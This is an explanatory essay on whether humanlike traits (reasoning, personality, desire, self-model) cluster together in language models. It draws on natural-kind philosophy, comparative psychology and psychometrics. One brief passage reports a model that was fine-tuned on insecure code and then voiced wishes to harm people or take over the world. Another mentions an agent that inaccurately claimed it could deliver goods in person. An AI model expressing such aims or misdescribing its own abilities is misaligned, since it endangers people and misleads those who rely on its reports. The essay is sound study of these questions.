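# Do humanlike psychological traits come bundled together in language models?

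## What does it mean for psychological traits to come bundled?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. They solve problems, and they also write as though they had a temperament, preferences and some idea of what they are. In humans, these traits come together. An adult who can follow an argument also has a character, desires and a sense of self. Whether the traits also come together in language models is an open question, and the answer determines how much one can infer about a model from any single trait.

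Many people who use a chatbot infer that because it reasons well, it probably also has a personality, wants things and knows itself. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (Shevlin, 2026) describes a survey of more than 3,000 people in seventy countries, roughly a third of whom reported having at some point believed that their chatbot was sentient or conscious. According to the surveyors, the main reason was adaptive behaviour, such as a gradual change of tone or an unprompted question that seemed curious, rather than statements of empathy. These respondents had seen one or two humanlike traits and inferred another that they could not see. This inference is sound for people, because the traits have gone together in everyone the respondents have ever met, but it is sound for chatbots only if the traits go together in them too. Traits can "go together" in several senses.

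### Reasoning, personality, desire and self-model

Researchers can study whether psychological traits come bundled in language models without deciding whether the models are conscious. As Shevlin points out, psychologists routinely study unconscious perception and attitudes, and students of animal behaviour explain what insects do without first settling whether insects feel anything. He also separates "shallow" mental concepts, such as belief and desire, which people apply based on behaviour, from "deep" ones, such as nausea, which depend on how a particular body and brain produce them. A program trained on text is unlikely to have nausea, but reasoning, personality, desire and a self-model all have a shallow reading, which refers only to what a system does and the computation behind it.

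Reasoning, in this sense, is the ability to combine information to reach correct answers that the system has not simply memorised. Correct answers are good evidence of reasoning but do not prove it. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a review of psychological testing applied to models, cites work in which leading systems such as OpenAI's o3 matched human accuracy on abstract puzzles but often relied on rules the puzzles' designers had not intended.

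Personality is a set of lasting tendencies to behave in one way where another system would behave differently. Personality tests record typical behaviour rather than scoring it as better or worse, as a reasoning test does. Lin (2025) observes in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* that "conscientiousness" in a language model cannot mean effortful self-discipline, though it might mean well-organised answers and meticulous attention to instructions. Psychologists call treating two different things as the same because they share a name the jingle fallacy, and it can make traits appear bundled when they are not. If a model's "conscientiousness" is just instruction-following, finding it alongside reasoning ability is little evidence that the human combination has reappeared.

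A desire is a disposition to act in ways that would bring something about if one's beliefs were true. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, take this definition from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who defined belief as a disposition to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if the belief were true. Philosophers who accept such definitions think a system can't have beliefs without desires, or desires without beliefs. This part of the bundle holds by definition, so no experiment could separate the two. Reasoning is not part of it, because a system might represent the world and draw correct conclusions from it while behaving too haphazardly to count as pursuing anything. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, uses the terms "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires", which are useful for studying the dispositions without first deciding whether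 a genuine mind has them.

A self-model is information that a system has about itself and uses: what it can do, how it tends to behave, what kind of thing it is. This information has to be at least partly accurate and has to affect how the system behaves, so fluent talk in the first person is not enough. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, recall that a Claude model running a small vending business told a customer it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a blazer and tie. The statement was about the speaker, but it described something the system could not do. Accuracy also depends on what "itself" refers to. "I began a minute ago" may be true of a single running instance, but it is certainly false of the model's weights (the numbers fixed by training). *This Is So Claude!* (2026) discusses experiments with six things "itself" could refer to, including these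 two, the character and the whole lineage of models.

### Three senses of "bundled"

The weakest claim is co-presence, meaning that a system with one trait also has the others. A chatbot that solves logic puzzles and shows steady preferences among tasks has both reasoning and something like desire. A traditional chess program lacks such a combination because it calculates very well but has nothing to report about itself.

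Two traits covary when systems that are higher in one tend to be higher, or lower, in the other. For example, reasoning and self-knowledge covary if the models that do best at logic also describe their own abilities most accurately.

Joint change means that intervening on one trait within a single system also alters others. Marks and colleagues describe a case in which researchers trained a model to write insecure computer code in response to simple programming requests, and the model afterwards also expressed wishes to harm people or to take over the world. Dissociation means that a trait is present, or changes, without another trait that accompanies it in people.

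It is tempting to treat these as three grades of one thing, so that strong evidence for one is some evidence for the rest. The human heart shows why this fails. Every living person has a heart and every living person has a brain, so co-presence is perfect. Now suppose that a survey records, for a thousand people, whether each has a heart. Every row holds the same entry. A correlation, which runs from -1 to +1 and measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together, is

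r = cov(x, y) / (s_x × s_y)

where cov(x, y) is the average product of the two quantities' deviations from their means, and s_x and s_y are their standard deviations, the usual measure of spread. For "has a heart" the deviations are all zero, so the spread is zero and the formula divides nothing by nothing. Having a heart correlates with no other trait at all. Yet if the heart stops, the brain fails within minutes, which is joint change of the most drastic kind.

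The same thing happens with language models. Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024), in *Cognitive Phantoms in LLMs Through the Lens of Latent Variables*, gave two personality questionnaires to three OpenAI models, about four hundred times each. One model, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, gave the same answer every time to some items, so the researchers had to leave it out of their main analysis. The method relies on variation in answers, so it couldn't show whether that model had the traits. Comparisons between models have the same limit. If developers trained every commercial chatbot to be equally polite, politeness would accompany reasoning in all of them, but a study of differences between chatbots would find no connection between the two because politeness wouldn't vary.

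Covariation can also occur without joint change. Children with larger shoes tend to read better because both shoe size and reading ability increase with age, but giving a child larger shoes wouldn't improve their reading. Similarly, a bigger training budget could raise two abilities of a language model together. *From Checklists to Clusters* (2025) distinguishes between what connects abilities within a person and across a population in human intelligence. Within a person, brain development and executive control help keep reasoning, memory and perception together. Across a population, schooling and shared culture shape which abilities occur together. The philosopher Richard Boyd based a theory of natural kinds on causes of this sort. Because the causes differ between the two levels, a correlation across systems is at best a hint about what keeps traits together within any one system.

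### How a language model is made

Training has two phases. In the first, pre-training, developers feed the model an enormous amount of text, split into tokens that are each a word or part of a word. At every point the model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and an automatic procedure then adjusts the model's billions of parameters to make the actual next token more probable. Goldstein and Levinstein use the opening of *Anna Karenina* as an example. When the model is given the sentence as far as "unhappy in its own", the procedure raises the probability of "way". This phase produces a base model, which will continue any text it is given.

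To predict text well, a language model needs more than a stock of phrases. Marks and colleagues gave a base model the start of a story in which Linda asks David, a former colleague, to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. To continue the story plausibly, the model needs some representation of what each character wants and knows. Pre-training therefore produces a model that can write many characters, or personas. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's documents. A speaker who is formal at work and casual with friends still has one persona, because they respond consistently to each kind of situation.

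Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. Developers set up dialogues between a user and a character named the Assistant, and adjust the model's parameters to bring the Assistant's replies closer to what they want. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) lists the usual methods: further training on selected conversations, reinforcement learning guided by human ratings, and training against a written specification. Some of this training targets character directly. *Open Character Training* (2025) describes how leading laboratories train for traits such as curiosity and open-mindedness, though the laboratories do not disclose the full details.

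This history gives reasons both to expect bundling and to doubt it. The characters in the training text mostly come from human authors, who give them traits that fit together, and a model that learns to write such characters may reproduce the combination. But a chatbot's manner is also partly a design decision, and developers can revise it without trying to change the chatbot's reasoning. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* raises the further possibility that post-training assembles the Assistant from fragments of many speakers' personas, in which case the Assistant could have no single human model.

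### Correlations, factors and what a test measures

Suppose a researcher gives two hundred language models four tests: logic puzzles, arithmetic, reading comprehension and a questionnaire about sociability. The numbers below are invented.

| Measure | Logic | Arithmetic | Reading | Sociability | Loading on the factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 1 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Arithmetic | 0.72 | 1 | 0.56 | 0 | 0.8 |
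| Reading | 0.63 | 0.56 | 1 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Sociability | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The first four columns of numbers are correlations. Models that do well at logic tend to do well at arithmetic and reading, while their sociability scores are unrelated to all three. Factor analysis is a statistical method for explaining such a table with a small number of underlying dimensions, called factors. One factor is enough here. Each measure has a loading, usually between -1 and +1, which measures how strongly it is tied to the factor, and the correlation between two measures should equal the product of their loadings. Logic and arithmetic give 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, as in the table. We can also work backwards from the correlations to a loading. Multiplying logic's correlations with arithmetic and reading, then dividing by the correlation between those two, gives 0.72 × 0.63 / 0.56 = 0.81, the square of logic's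 loading.

A general factor is one on which every measure in a set loads positively. The three ability tests have a general factor, but the full set of four measures does not, because sociability doesn't load on the same factor as the tests. The factor structure is the number of factors and which measures load on each. Real data never fit this neatly, so researchers have to judge how many factors to keep.

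Even in the tidy version, the zeros for sociability do not mean that the models lack it. All two hundred might be extremely sociable, with small differences that are unrelated to reasoning. We also can't tell from the mathematics what the factor is. It could be reasoning ability or amount of training, since either would produce the same table.

The answer also depends on the quality of the tests, which has two parts. The first is reliability, meaning that repeating a measurement gives the same result. For language models, Lin distinguishes consistency across repeated runs of one prompt, across differently worded prompts with the same meaning, and across technical settings and model versions. A model can be consistent across repeated runs but very inconsistent across rewordings. In one case he cites, GPT-4's accuracy on a test of reasoning about other people's mistaken beliefs fell from 97.5%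 to zero when the story placed an object on a box instead of in it.

A test is valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. According to Peereboom and colleagues, this requires that the trait exists in the system and that changes in the trait cause changes in the answers. A test can be reliable, meaning that it gives consistent results, without being valid. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) gave seven psychological instruments to nine models, five times each in Chinese and in English, and the answers were reproducible enough to identify which model had produced them. Even this high reliability leaves open whether the sociability scores, for example, reflect sociability or a tendency to agree with whatever the questionnaire states, which is one form of response bias.

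### The problem of the unit

When researchers apply factor analysis to language models, it is far from obvious what should count as a respondent. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) states that factor analysis needs correlations from a sample of some population and assumes that the loadings are the same for every member. When psychologists test people, each respondent is a person. Studies of language models have used at least four different populations, and the choice of population determines which question a study answers.

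The easiest option is to run one model many times. Peereboom and colleagues did this, drawing a different setting for the randomness of the output on each run, and explicitly assumed that a model resembles a population from which one can draw samples. The runs in such a design differ mostly through chance in the choice of words. Any structure in that variation is a property of one model's output and can't show how models differ from each other. Lin warns that treating repeated responses as independent participants is pseudoreplication, an error familiar from experiments in which one person reads forty sentences and the analyst counts forty people.

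A second approach keeps the single model and has it play many personas. If it is told to answer as a shy librarian and then as a boastful salesman, its ratings for "talkative" and "assertive" will probably rise and fall together. Ye and colleagues note that this measures how well a model can be steered and how faithfully it plays roles. A humanlike factor structure in such data would show that the model has learned which traits go together in people, or in descriptions of people. Its default Assistant might still lack those traits or link them differently. There is some reason to suspect this, because the review cites evidence that the values a model expresses by default and those it expresses on instruction depend on partly different internal components.

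Comparing different models comes closest to what psychologists do with people. It presupposes that models differ in stable ways, and Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, tested exactly that. They had ten openly available models rate over 100,000 words on fourteen scales, such as how arousing, concrete or moral each word is, with five repetitions, for a total of 74.9 million ratings. They then split each rating into parts:

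rating = overall mean + word + model + (model × word) + noise

The "word" part is what all the models agree on. The "model" part is a model's general bias towards high or low ratings. The "model × word" part is a model's particular reaction to a word after subtracting the other two, and it is the study's measure of individuality. It made up 16.9% of the variance on average, ranging from 4.8% for how pleasant a word is to 34% for how strongly it suggests a gender. A model's peculiarities on one scale were also easier to predict from its own peculiarities on the other scales than from those of other models. So there are real differences between the models to correlate. The study does not establish whether these differences carry over to behaviour outside word ratings. Ten models is also a small population, especially since two came from Alibaba's Qwen3 family and two from OpenAI's gpt-oss family.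 Lin suggests twenty or more for stable estimates of how models vary.

The last population consists of retrained copies of one model. The copies start out identical and differ only in what researchers have since taught them, so comparing them directly tests whether traits change together. *Story Imprinting* (2026), for example, trained a model on third-person stories about human characters and found that the Assistant's own traits shifted, even though the stories contained no direct evidence about the Assistant. Comparing finished products from different companies could not have shown this, because those products differ in many ways at once.

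The statistical problem rests on a philosophical question about what the traits belong to. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) reviews the candidates. One is the model itself, an abstract function fixed by its architecture and weights. Another is a physical instance, a piece of hardware running the model, though a single conversation may pass through several machines and a single machine may serve many conversations. A third is a virtual instance, the model as it runs in one conversation, wherever the computing takes place. Chalmers prefers the conversation thread, which can continue even if the model is switched partway through. Beckmann and Butlin add two candidates based on personas.

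Another philosopher, Jonathan Birch, doubts that anything in a conversation persists enough to qualify, since only the transcript and the unchanging weights connect one step to the next. Beckmann and Butlin reply that in Llama 3 70B, a mid-sized model from Meta, the prediction at the 101st token draws on 64,000 separate links to earlier positions, each carrying 128 numbers. This is far more than the transcript contains, although Birch could answer that the transcript and the weights are enough to recompute all of it.

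Whether traits count as bundled can depend on whether we attribute them to the model or to an agent that exists only within one conversation, even when the evidence is the same. Language models are very sensitive to wording, which Goldstein and Levinstein consider perhaps the most serious threat to the idea that they have desires at all. They explore two replies. The first is that each conversation produces a separate agent, so the one that wants to win at chess is different from the one that writes poetry the next day and has no interest in chess. If the first reply is right, reasoning and desire occur together in every conversation, but the underlying model can reason without having lasting desires of its own. The second is that a single stable aim, such as pleasing the user, underlies all the varied behavior, in which case the model itself has both reasoning and desire.

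## Why would traits cluster at all?

Inferring one trait from another is safe only if something makes them go together, whether they belong to a model, a conversation or a character. Somebody who hears barking behind a fence can expect a tail, four legs and a good nose, because the same processes produce all of these in dogs. Knowing that a person was born on a Tuesday supports almost no such inferences. Philosophers call categories like "dog" natural kinds. Vets routinely generalise from one dog to the next, even though biological species don't seem to have essences, properties that all members of a kind have and nothing else has, as every molecule of water has the structure H2O. Many philosophers used to assume that the members of every natural kind must share an essence.

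In the late 1980s Boyd began to develop a theory that explains such generalisations without appealing to essences. He proposed that many natural kinds are homeostatic property clusters, which are sets of properties that often occur together because some causal mechanism keeps them together. In biology, homeostasis is the process by which a body keeps conditions such as temperature or blood sugar steady, and Boyd used the term partly as a metaphor.

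### Boyd's theory, clause by clause

The properties have to occur together, and they have to do so contingently. Dogs tend to have four legs, two eyes, one mouth, a keen sense of smell and a habit of barking. Nothing in the meaning of "bark" guarantees a keen sense of smell, so the pattern had to be discovered and might have been different. A table of correlations would satisfy this clause.

Some mechanism also has to keep the properties together. For dogs, *Scientific kinds* (Ereshefsky and Reydon, 2014) lists shared genealogy, similar development and exposure to similar environments. Boyd allowed that the properties may support one another directly, as the heart supplies the lungs with blood and the lungs supply the heart with oxygen, or that an underlying process may produce them all. He made the mechanism part of the kind's definition, alongside the cluster, because the members of a kind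 can vary so much. A wolfhound, for example, looks more like a wolf than like a chihuahua, so nobody could pick out the cluster of dog properties before knowing roughly which animals are dogs.

The clustering must matter causally, meaning that sorting things this way lets people explain and predict what they otherwise couldn't. A vet who knows that a drug works in twenty dogs can expect it to work in the twenty-first. The animals that crossed a particular bridge last Tuesday also form a definite set, and they might share several properties by chance, but treating one of them doesn't teach a vet how to treat another.

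Boyd expected some members of a kind to lack some of its typical traits. A dog that has lost a leg or was born deaf is still a dog. So is a sterile dog, even though it takes no part in the interbreeding that helps keep the species uniform. Biologists learn how much a missing trait matters from studying the mechanisms that keep the traits together, not from the definition of "dog".

In some cases, no fact settles whether an animal belongs to a species. Wolves and dogs interbreed, and their descendants may have any proportion of wolf ancestry. *From Checklists to Clusters*, which applies Boyd's theory to the evaluation of AI systems, gives another example, ring species, in which neighbouring populations interbreed all along a chain but the populations at its two ends do not interbreed with each other. A biologist could know everything about such a chain and still be unable to say where one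 species stops, because no boundary exists. Similarly, researchers could complete every experiment on a language model and find that there is no yes-or-no answer to whether it has the human combination of traits.

### Eight kinds of flexibility

Boyd's theory leaves open which psychological categories, if any, are clusters of this kind. In *A Property Cluster Theory of Cognition*, Cameron Buckner argues that cognition is one. He starts from comparative psychology, the study of animal minds, because its researchers have to decide whether an animal solved a task by thinking or by something simpler, such as a reflex or a learned association. They test for flexible behaviour, and Buckner identifies eight forms of flexibility in their tests.

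| Form of flexibility | What the animal can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Context-sensitivity | React differently to one signal in different settings | On hearing an eagle alarm, vervet monkeys in a treetop run out of the tree, while those in bushes crouch deeper |
| Speed | Solve new problems without long trial and error | After many similar puzzles, Harlow's monkeys could use the first trial of a new one to work out what mattered |
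| Class formation | Sort things into members and non-members, beyond mere resemblance | Pigeons that had seen many triangles responded much less to shapes that were not triangles |
| Higher-order and abstract learning | Grasp relations between relations | Sarah, a chimpanzee, completed analogies such as "banana is to banana peel as orange is to orange peel" |
| Multi-modality | Combine information from different senses | Horses looked longer when the call they heard did not match the horse they had just seen leave |
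| Inhibition | Stop or reverse a learned response | An animal switches its choice after the experimenter swaps which option earns a reward |
| Monotonic integration | Arrange things in an order | After learning A over B, B over C, C over D and D over E, an animal prefers B to D |
| Expectation generation and monitoring | Form expectations and register their failure | Rooks looked longer at pictures of a container floating above a platform than at pictures of one resting on it |

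In the test of ordering, the experimenter trains the animal only on neighbouring pairs and always rewards the choice of the earlier letter. B is rewarded over C but not over A, and D is rewarded over E but not over C, so each is the correct choice in one of its two pairs. An animal that had only attached a value to each symbol should choose between B and D at random, whereas one that had put the symbols in order should choose B.

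Buckner does not require all eight, but one or two are not enough. Many animals learn very quickly to avoid a food that made them ill, so they seem to have one of the eight, speed. However, this learning connects only tastes with nausea, and the animal seems unable to suppress it quickly, so Buckner doesn't count it as cognition. By the same rule, a single impressive ability would not be enough for a machine.

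One of the eight concerns desire as well as reasoning. Buckner describes a test that the psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson proposed for a cat that walks to its food bowl at mealtimes. The bowl would move away when the cat approached and come closer when it retreated. If the cat acts on a belief about where the food is and a desire to eat it, it should learn to walk away from the bowl. To check for the desire, they suggested feeding the cat first and seeing whether it walks to the bowl less, which it would not do if the walking were a reflex.

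Buckner concedes that the experiments barely address the separate question of whether the eight forms go together. Mastering an experimental method takes effort, so most research groups study only one or two of these abilities. A sceptic could say that psychologists group the abilities together for historical reasons, because behaviourists, who explained behaviour without reference to inner states, couldn't predict any of them. Buckner replies first that tool use, innovation, imitation, speed of learning and the ability to reverse a learned choice correlate across a range of bird and mammal species. Negative correlations appear to be rare, although one would expect many if unrelated abilities competed for the same biological resources.

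These correlations do not establish a shared mechanism, since an animal might use separate ones for learning places and for learning ranks. Buckner therefore looks for a shared mechanism in the brain and considers two candidates. One is the medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus. Studies of brain damage link this region to context-sensitivity, inhibition, the ordering of events and the combining of senses. It may have evolved to map space, and the same circuitry could then have handled other relations, such as sequence and rank. The other candidate is a pattern of connections that recurs in many networks across the brain. Buckner thinks the two proposals may be compatible, but the evidence for either is incomplete. In the figures he cites, hippocampal volume predicts only 11.5% of the variance in cognitive abilities, far less than measures that include the whole cortex.

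Buckner compares cognition to metal. Chemists grouped metals by their lustre, density and conductivity long before anyone could explain why these properties occur together. They do because metals have partly filled outer electron shells, which let electrons move freely through the material. The same theory explains why gold and lithium differ greatly and why mercury is liquid at room temperature. Buckner suggests that octopuses and bees might be unusual cases of cognition, as mercury is an unusual metal.

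The idea of a shared mechanism also helps us interpret cases where a simple process passes a test of thought. The neuroscientist Michael Frank and colleagues built a computer model that prefers B to D using only learned associations, and offered it as an alternative to explanations that involve reasoning. Buckner replies that the model succeeds because its network, which imitates the medial temporal lobe, represents combinations of stimuli. An animal with such a network should have many of the other kinds of flexibility too. So finding that a process is associative at the lowest level does not rule out cognition, and it is more useful to ask which other tests the same process would pass. This also applies to language models, whose critics often point out that they only predict the next word.

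Buckner's theory covers only some of the traits in the bundle. It focuses on reasoning, and includes desire through the tests of inhibition. He also wants a theory of cognition to unify several capacities, including metacognition, or knowledge of one's own knowledge, but he doesn't include temperament. His theory therefore gives some reason to expect reasoning and desire to occur together in animals, but no reason to expect any particular personality alongside them.

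### Does a cluster need a mechanism?

Philosophers disagree about whether Boyd was right to insist on mechanisms. Slater (2014), in *Natural Kindness*, argues that a mechanism is neither sufficient nor necessary for a cluster to be dependable. He gives the example of the thermostat in his guest room, which keeps the temperature steady only while it has power, so the temperature won't be dependable if the wiring is unreliable. A robot could switch the thermostat back on, but then something would have to keep the robot running.

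Slater uses fruit flies to argue that traits can cluster without a mechanism holding them together. *Drosophila persimilis* and *Drosophila pseudoobscura* look nearly identical but do not interbreed, so interbreeding can't be keeping them alike. They have a common origin, and Slater thinks their resemblance may persist simply because nothing has disturbed it.

He proposes to drop the mechanism and require only that the cluster be stable in the right way. Peg, Quinn, Ralph, Sarah and Tim are a clique. Anyone who spots Peg, Quinn and Ralph at the mall can bet that Sarah and Tim are there as well. Write φ for having a good many of the properties in a cluster, and φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on for having particular smaller groups of them. The cluster has what Slater calls cliquish stability when, for many of these smaller groups,

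robustly: (φ₁ ⇒ φ) and (φ₂ ⇒ φ) and (φ₃ ⇒ φ) and so on

The arrow means "makes probable". "Robustly" means that the links would still hold if other circumstances had been different, an idea Slater adapts from Marc Lange's work on laws of nature. The definition requires the properties to come and go together, but they don't have to last. The friends may leave the mall after five minutes, and a chatbot could lose all its traits between conversations.

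In another respect, the definition is stricter than it looks, because each smaller group contains several properties. Finding one property alone need not indicate that the others are present. The survey respondents who inferred consciousness from a chatbot's adaptive behaviour had seen little more than one property.

Onishi and Serpico object that an account without causes can't explain some of the inferences that scientists make. This objection is pressing for language models because developers often change how they train them. Suppose that reasoning and steady preferences correlate across every model now in use. Without knowing why, nobody can say whether the correlation will survive the next change in training. Slater could answer that a correlation that broke so easily was never robust. But researchers would still have to find out whether it was robust, and the obvious way is to change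 some things and see what happens to the rest. They would look for a mechanism in the same way.

If mechanisms do matter, somebody has to decide which ones count. In *Mechanisms and natural kinds*, Craver (2009) argues that scientists rely on convention when they choose which mechanisms define a kind, when they judge that two mechanisms are of the same type, and when they decide where one mechanism ends and another begins. Slater gives the example of his liver cells and his wife's. Physically separate processes give the two sets of cells their character, so calling them one kind of cell means counting those processes as one kind of mechanism. If a kind of mechanism is itself a cluster that needs a mechanism, somebody also has to decide which of those underlying mechanisms count.

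A defender of Boyd can hope that the questions stop at a mechanism with an essence, such as a fixed molecular structure. Slater grants that this may sometimes happen but sees no reason to expect it always will. Other philosophers apply the theory case by case. In *Diseases as Homeostatic Property Clusters*, de Canson argues that the bodily process behind a disease is a mechanism that makes the disease's symptoms, biological signs, response to treatment and likely course tend to occur together. Onishi and Serpico accept more of Craver's point and conclude that any satisfactory account of kinds will involve human interests.

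Whether people and language models belong to one psychological kind depends on how loosely we describe the mechanism that makes human traits cluster. If traits cluster because people learn from other people, then training on human text is the same type of mechanism, and people and models belong to one kind. If the mechanism is a child's dependence on the adults who feed and comfort it, no language model has it, and they belong to different kinds. The choice of description doesn't affect whether retraining a model to reason differently also changes its preferences, which an experimenter can test directly.

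The choice of mechanism also affects what a dissociation means. *Dissociable Realization and Kind Splitting* explains that neuroscientists typically divide memory into several kinds because one kind can fail while another survives. A parallel argument would split the self into as many selves as there are systems that realise it, "which is a bit like having no self at all". The paper accepts the argument for memory but rejects it for the self, arguing that the two involve different kinds of realisation. So if a model does well at algebra and badly at predicting its own mistakes, a researcher could conclude either that reasoning can exist without self-knowledge or that "reasoning" was never a single thing.

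Ereshefsky and Reydon object instead that Boyd's theory leaves out kinds that scientists use successfully. Microbiologists, for example, classify bacteria without mentioning causes. They build a family tree from a genetic marker, set the threshold for a species at about 70% similarity in a test that matches strands of DNA, and then compare as many observable traits as they can. The 70% figure is where genetic and observable similarities tend to coincide, and isn't derived from a theory.

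Functional kinds pose a different problem because their members, such as spiders and eagles in the kind "predator", share a function but may share little else. Other kinds have members that persistently differ, such as caterpillars and butterflies of one species, or a slime mould that lives for a time as separate amoebas and later as a single slug-like stalk. Ereshefsky and Reydon would judge a classification by whether its sorting rules serve its aim, whether its principles are testable, and whether it does better than rival classifications.

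Boyd's reply about persistent differences was that all members of a species might share conditional properties, such as having a certain feature if male. Ereshefsky and Reydon answer, with an example from the philosopher P. D. Magnus, that no biological mechanism in a female duck makes it true that she would have a green head if she were male. The same conditional could be applied to things that aren't ducks at all, such as the Eiffel Tower.

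One could also reply that Boyd never meant his theory to cover every kind. Magnus argues in *NK≠HPC* that the theory as most philosophers understand it differs from Boyd's own. Ereshefsky and Reydon anticipate this reply, and think that restricting natural kinds to those that support inference prejudges what scientists want classifications for.

The restricted version is enough for the traits of language models, because inferring that a model has desires from the fact that it reasons requires a cluster that supports inference. Functional kinds are still a reason for caution. "Reasoner" may be a word like "predator", which applies to anything that does a certain job, in which case things that reason need not share anything else.

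Serpico and Guala (2025), in *Natural Kinds as Homeorhetic Dynamic Systems*, criticise the theory for describing kinds at a single moment. They emphasise homeorhesis, the tendency to stay on a course, over homeostasis, the tendency to return to a steady state. They borrow the biologist Conrad Waddington's picture of a ball rolling down a hillside of branching valleys. At a fork, a disturbance can send the ball into either valley, and the slopes then keep it there.

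In this view, things belong to the same kind if they follow the same valley. Just below a fork, two balls in different valleys may be closer to each other than to their own destinations, so grouping them by their current positions would be wrong. For example, measures of weight relative to height spread smoothly across a population, with no gap between healthy and unhealthy. But the body tends to maintain both severe obesity and severe undernourishment, and some people in the middle may already be heading for one of them.

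Serpico and Guala offer this as a supplement to Boyd's theory, since a homeostatic cluster is what an observer sees during a stable stretch of a system's course. They admit that scientists often can't locate a fork and that human interests affect which forks seem worth studying. For language models, their revision is a reason to compare copies saved at successive stages of training, because two models with the same traits today might respond differently to more training. The analogy fails in one respect, because Serpico and Guala stress that a system can rarely return to an earlier state, whereas a developer can reload a copy of the model from before the fork and train it differently. Researchers can therefore test the effect of a fork far more directly in a language model than in a cell or an empire.

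### Bundled by definition

Boyd and most of his critics treat a bundle of traits as something for scientists to discover. The philosopher Donald Davidson thought that much of the bundling follows from what a belief is. In "Rational Animals" (1982), he discussed a dog that chases a cat and then barks up an oak tree, apparently thinking the cat is up there. Davidson asked what could make the dog's supposed belief a belief about a tree. A creature with such a belief must surely believe other things about trees too, such as that they grow or have leaves. It could lack any one of these beliefs, but if it lacked nearly all of them, there would be no reason to say it was thinking of a tree.

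Davidson said much the same about the other attitudes. A dog's barking up a tree is evidence that it believes a cat is there only if it wants the cat, and evidence that it wants the cat only if it believes the cat is there. He concluded that beliefs exist only within a large network of other beliefs, desires and intentions, a position called holism.

Davidson also held that a believer must have the concept of belief. Someone who thinks there is a coin in their pocket is surprised to find the pocket empty. According to Davidson, this surprise involves realising that what they believed was false, which is a belief about their own belief. If he is right, any believer has at least the beginnings of a self-model. He thought that only creatures with language could have the concept of belief, and that dogs therefore have no beliefs.

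The argument about the network is more convincing than the one about surprise. The rooks in Buckner's survey looked longer at impossible pictures, which suggests that an animal can register a failed expectation without thinking about its own thoughts. Davidson could answer that the rooks were not surprised in his sense, but he would then need an independent reason to think that belief requires that kind of surprise. Anyone who is confident that dogs have beliefs will also take his conclusion as a sign that a premise is false. Even if he was right about everything, holism connects only belief, desire and some self-knowledge, so it doesn't imply that a believer must be sociable or anxious.

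*Properties of LoTs: The Footprints or the Bear Itself?* (McGrath, Russin and colleagues, 2023) offers a way to tell the two sorts of bundle apart. It discusses the language of thought, the hypothesis that thinking takes place in an internal code structured like sentences. Any property on a list of this code's characteristics, the paper points out, could be diagnostic, meaning a sign that the code is present, or constitutive, meaning part of what it is for the code to be present. Footprints and claw marks are diagnostic of a bear, and they turn up together because the bear made both. Being unmarried and being a man are constitutive of being a bachelor, so no mechanism is needed to explain why they go together in every bachelor.

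McGrath and colleagues argue that diagnostic properties need an underlying mechanism to cluster, while constitutive properties do not really cluster. They add that the choice between treating properties as diagnostic or constitutive determines whether neural networks are alternatives to a language of thought or possible ways of implementing one.

The distinction matters for a chatbot that picks the same tasks every time it has a choice. If steady choice is a sign of desire, the chatbot could choose steadily without having the desire, so researchers should look for other things that a desire would cause. If a desire consists in a disposition to choose this way, as in Stalnaker's definition, then establishing the disposition establishes the desire. A researcher who switches between the two readings can seem to discover a link between choice and desire that actually follows from her definition.

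The two views also interpret surprising results differently. If a program reasoned superbly but had no goals, a follower of Boyd would conclude that reasoning and having goals can occur separately, while a follower of Davidson would deny that the program has beliefs and look for another word for what it does.

### Three predictions for language models

Where traits are causally connected, whether to expect the same clusters in language models depends on whether the models share the causes. Human traits are plausibly held together in part by bodies, childhoods and ancestors that had to survive, and language models have none of these. Because a body has needs, a person's reasoning has a purpose from the start. A child learns to speak, to control its impulses and to think of itself as one person among others during the same years and from the same adults. Evolution selects whole organisms, so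 an animal that planned well but had no urge to eat would leave few descendants. *From Checklists to Clusters* adds processes within a single brain, including the strengthening of connections between neurons and strategies for managing one's own thinking.

The simplest prediction is therefore that these traits won't cluster in language models. A model could reason very well without having settled preferences, or present a vivid character with no knowledge of its own abilities. But if Slater is right about the fruit flies, a pattern can persist after the processes that produced it are gone, so the traits might still cluster in models that lack the human mechanisms.

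Human traits also cluster in the characters people write about. A model trained on human text might therefore copy the cluster without the causes that produced it in people. Perhaps the persona is a new mechanism that holds the traits together.

*Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) offers some support. It found that learning to predict language can by itself produce humanlike representations of concepts. Concepts are not character traits, so the result shows only that prediction can reproduce one part of human mental organisation. A model might also copy people as writers describe them, including any mistakes writers make about which traits go together. Researchers could check this by finding traits that people wrongly expect to go together and testing whether they do so in the model.

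A third possibility is that training bundles traits that don't cluster in people. Suppose raters prefer replies that are polite and thorough, and in which the assistant denies having feelings. Post-training would then strengthen all three tendencies together, although in people thoroughness has no obvious connection with denying that one has feelings. The traits would have a common cause, and each would be evidence for the others, as Boyd requires.

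| Prediction | Comparison of many models | Retraining one trait | Base model and finished assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cluster falls apart | Traits that go together in people vary independently, even on reliable tests | The other traits stay as they were | Neither has a stable pattern |
| Human text copies it | Correlations resemble those in people, including the weak and negative ones | The traits that accompany it in people change with it | The pattern is already present in characters that the base model writes |
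| Training produces a different cluster | The same unhuman correlations recur across models with similar training | Other traits change in a repeatable way that is unusual in people | The pattern appears during post-training and depends on the method |

Finding all the traits in one model would not show which of these predictions is right, because a developer could have trained unrelated traits separately. Retraining would reveal this, since the developer could remove one trait and leave the others intact.

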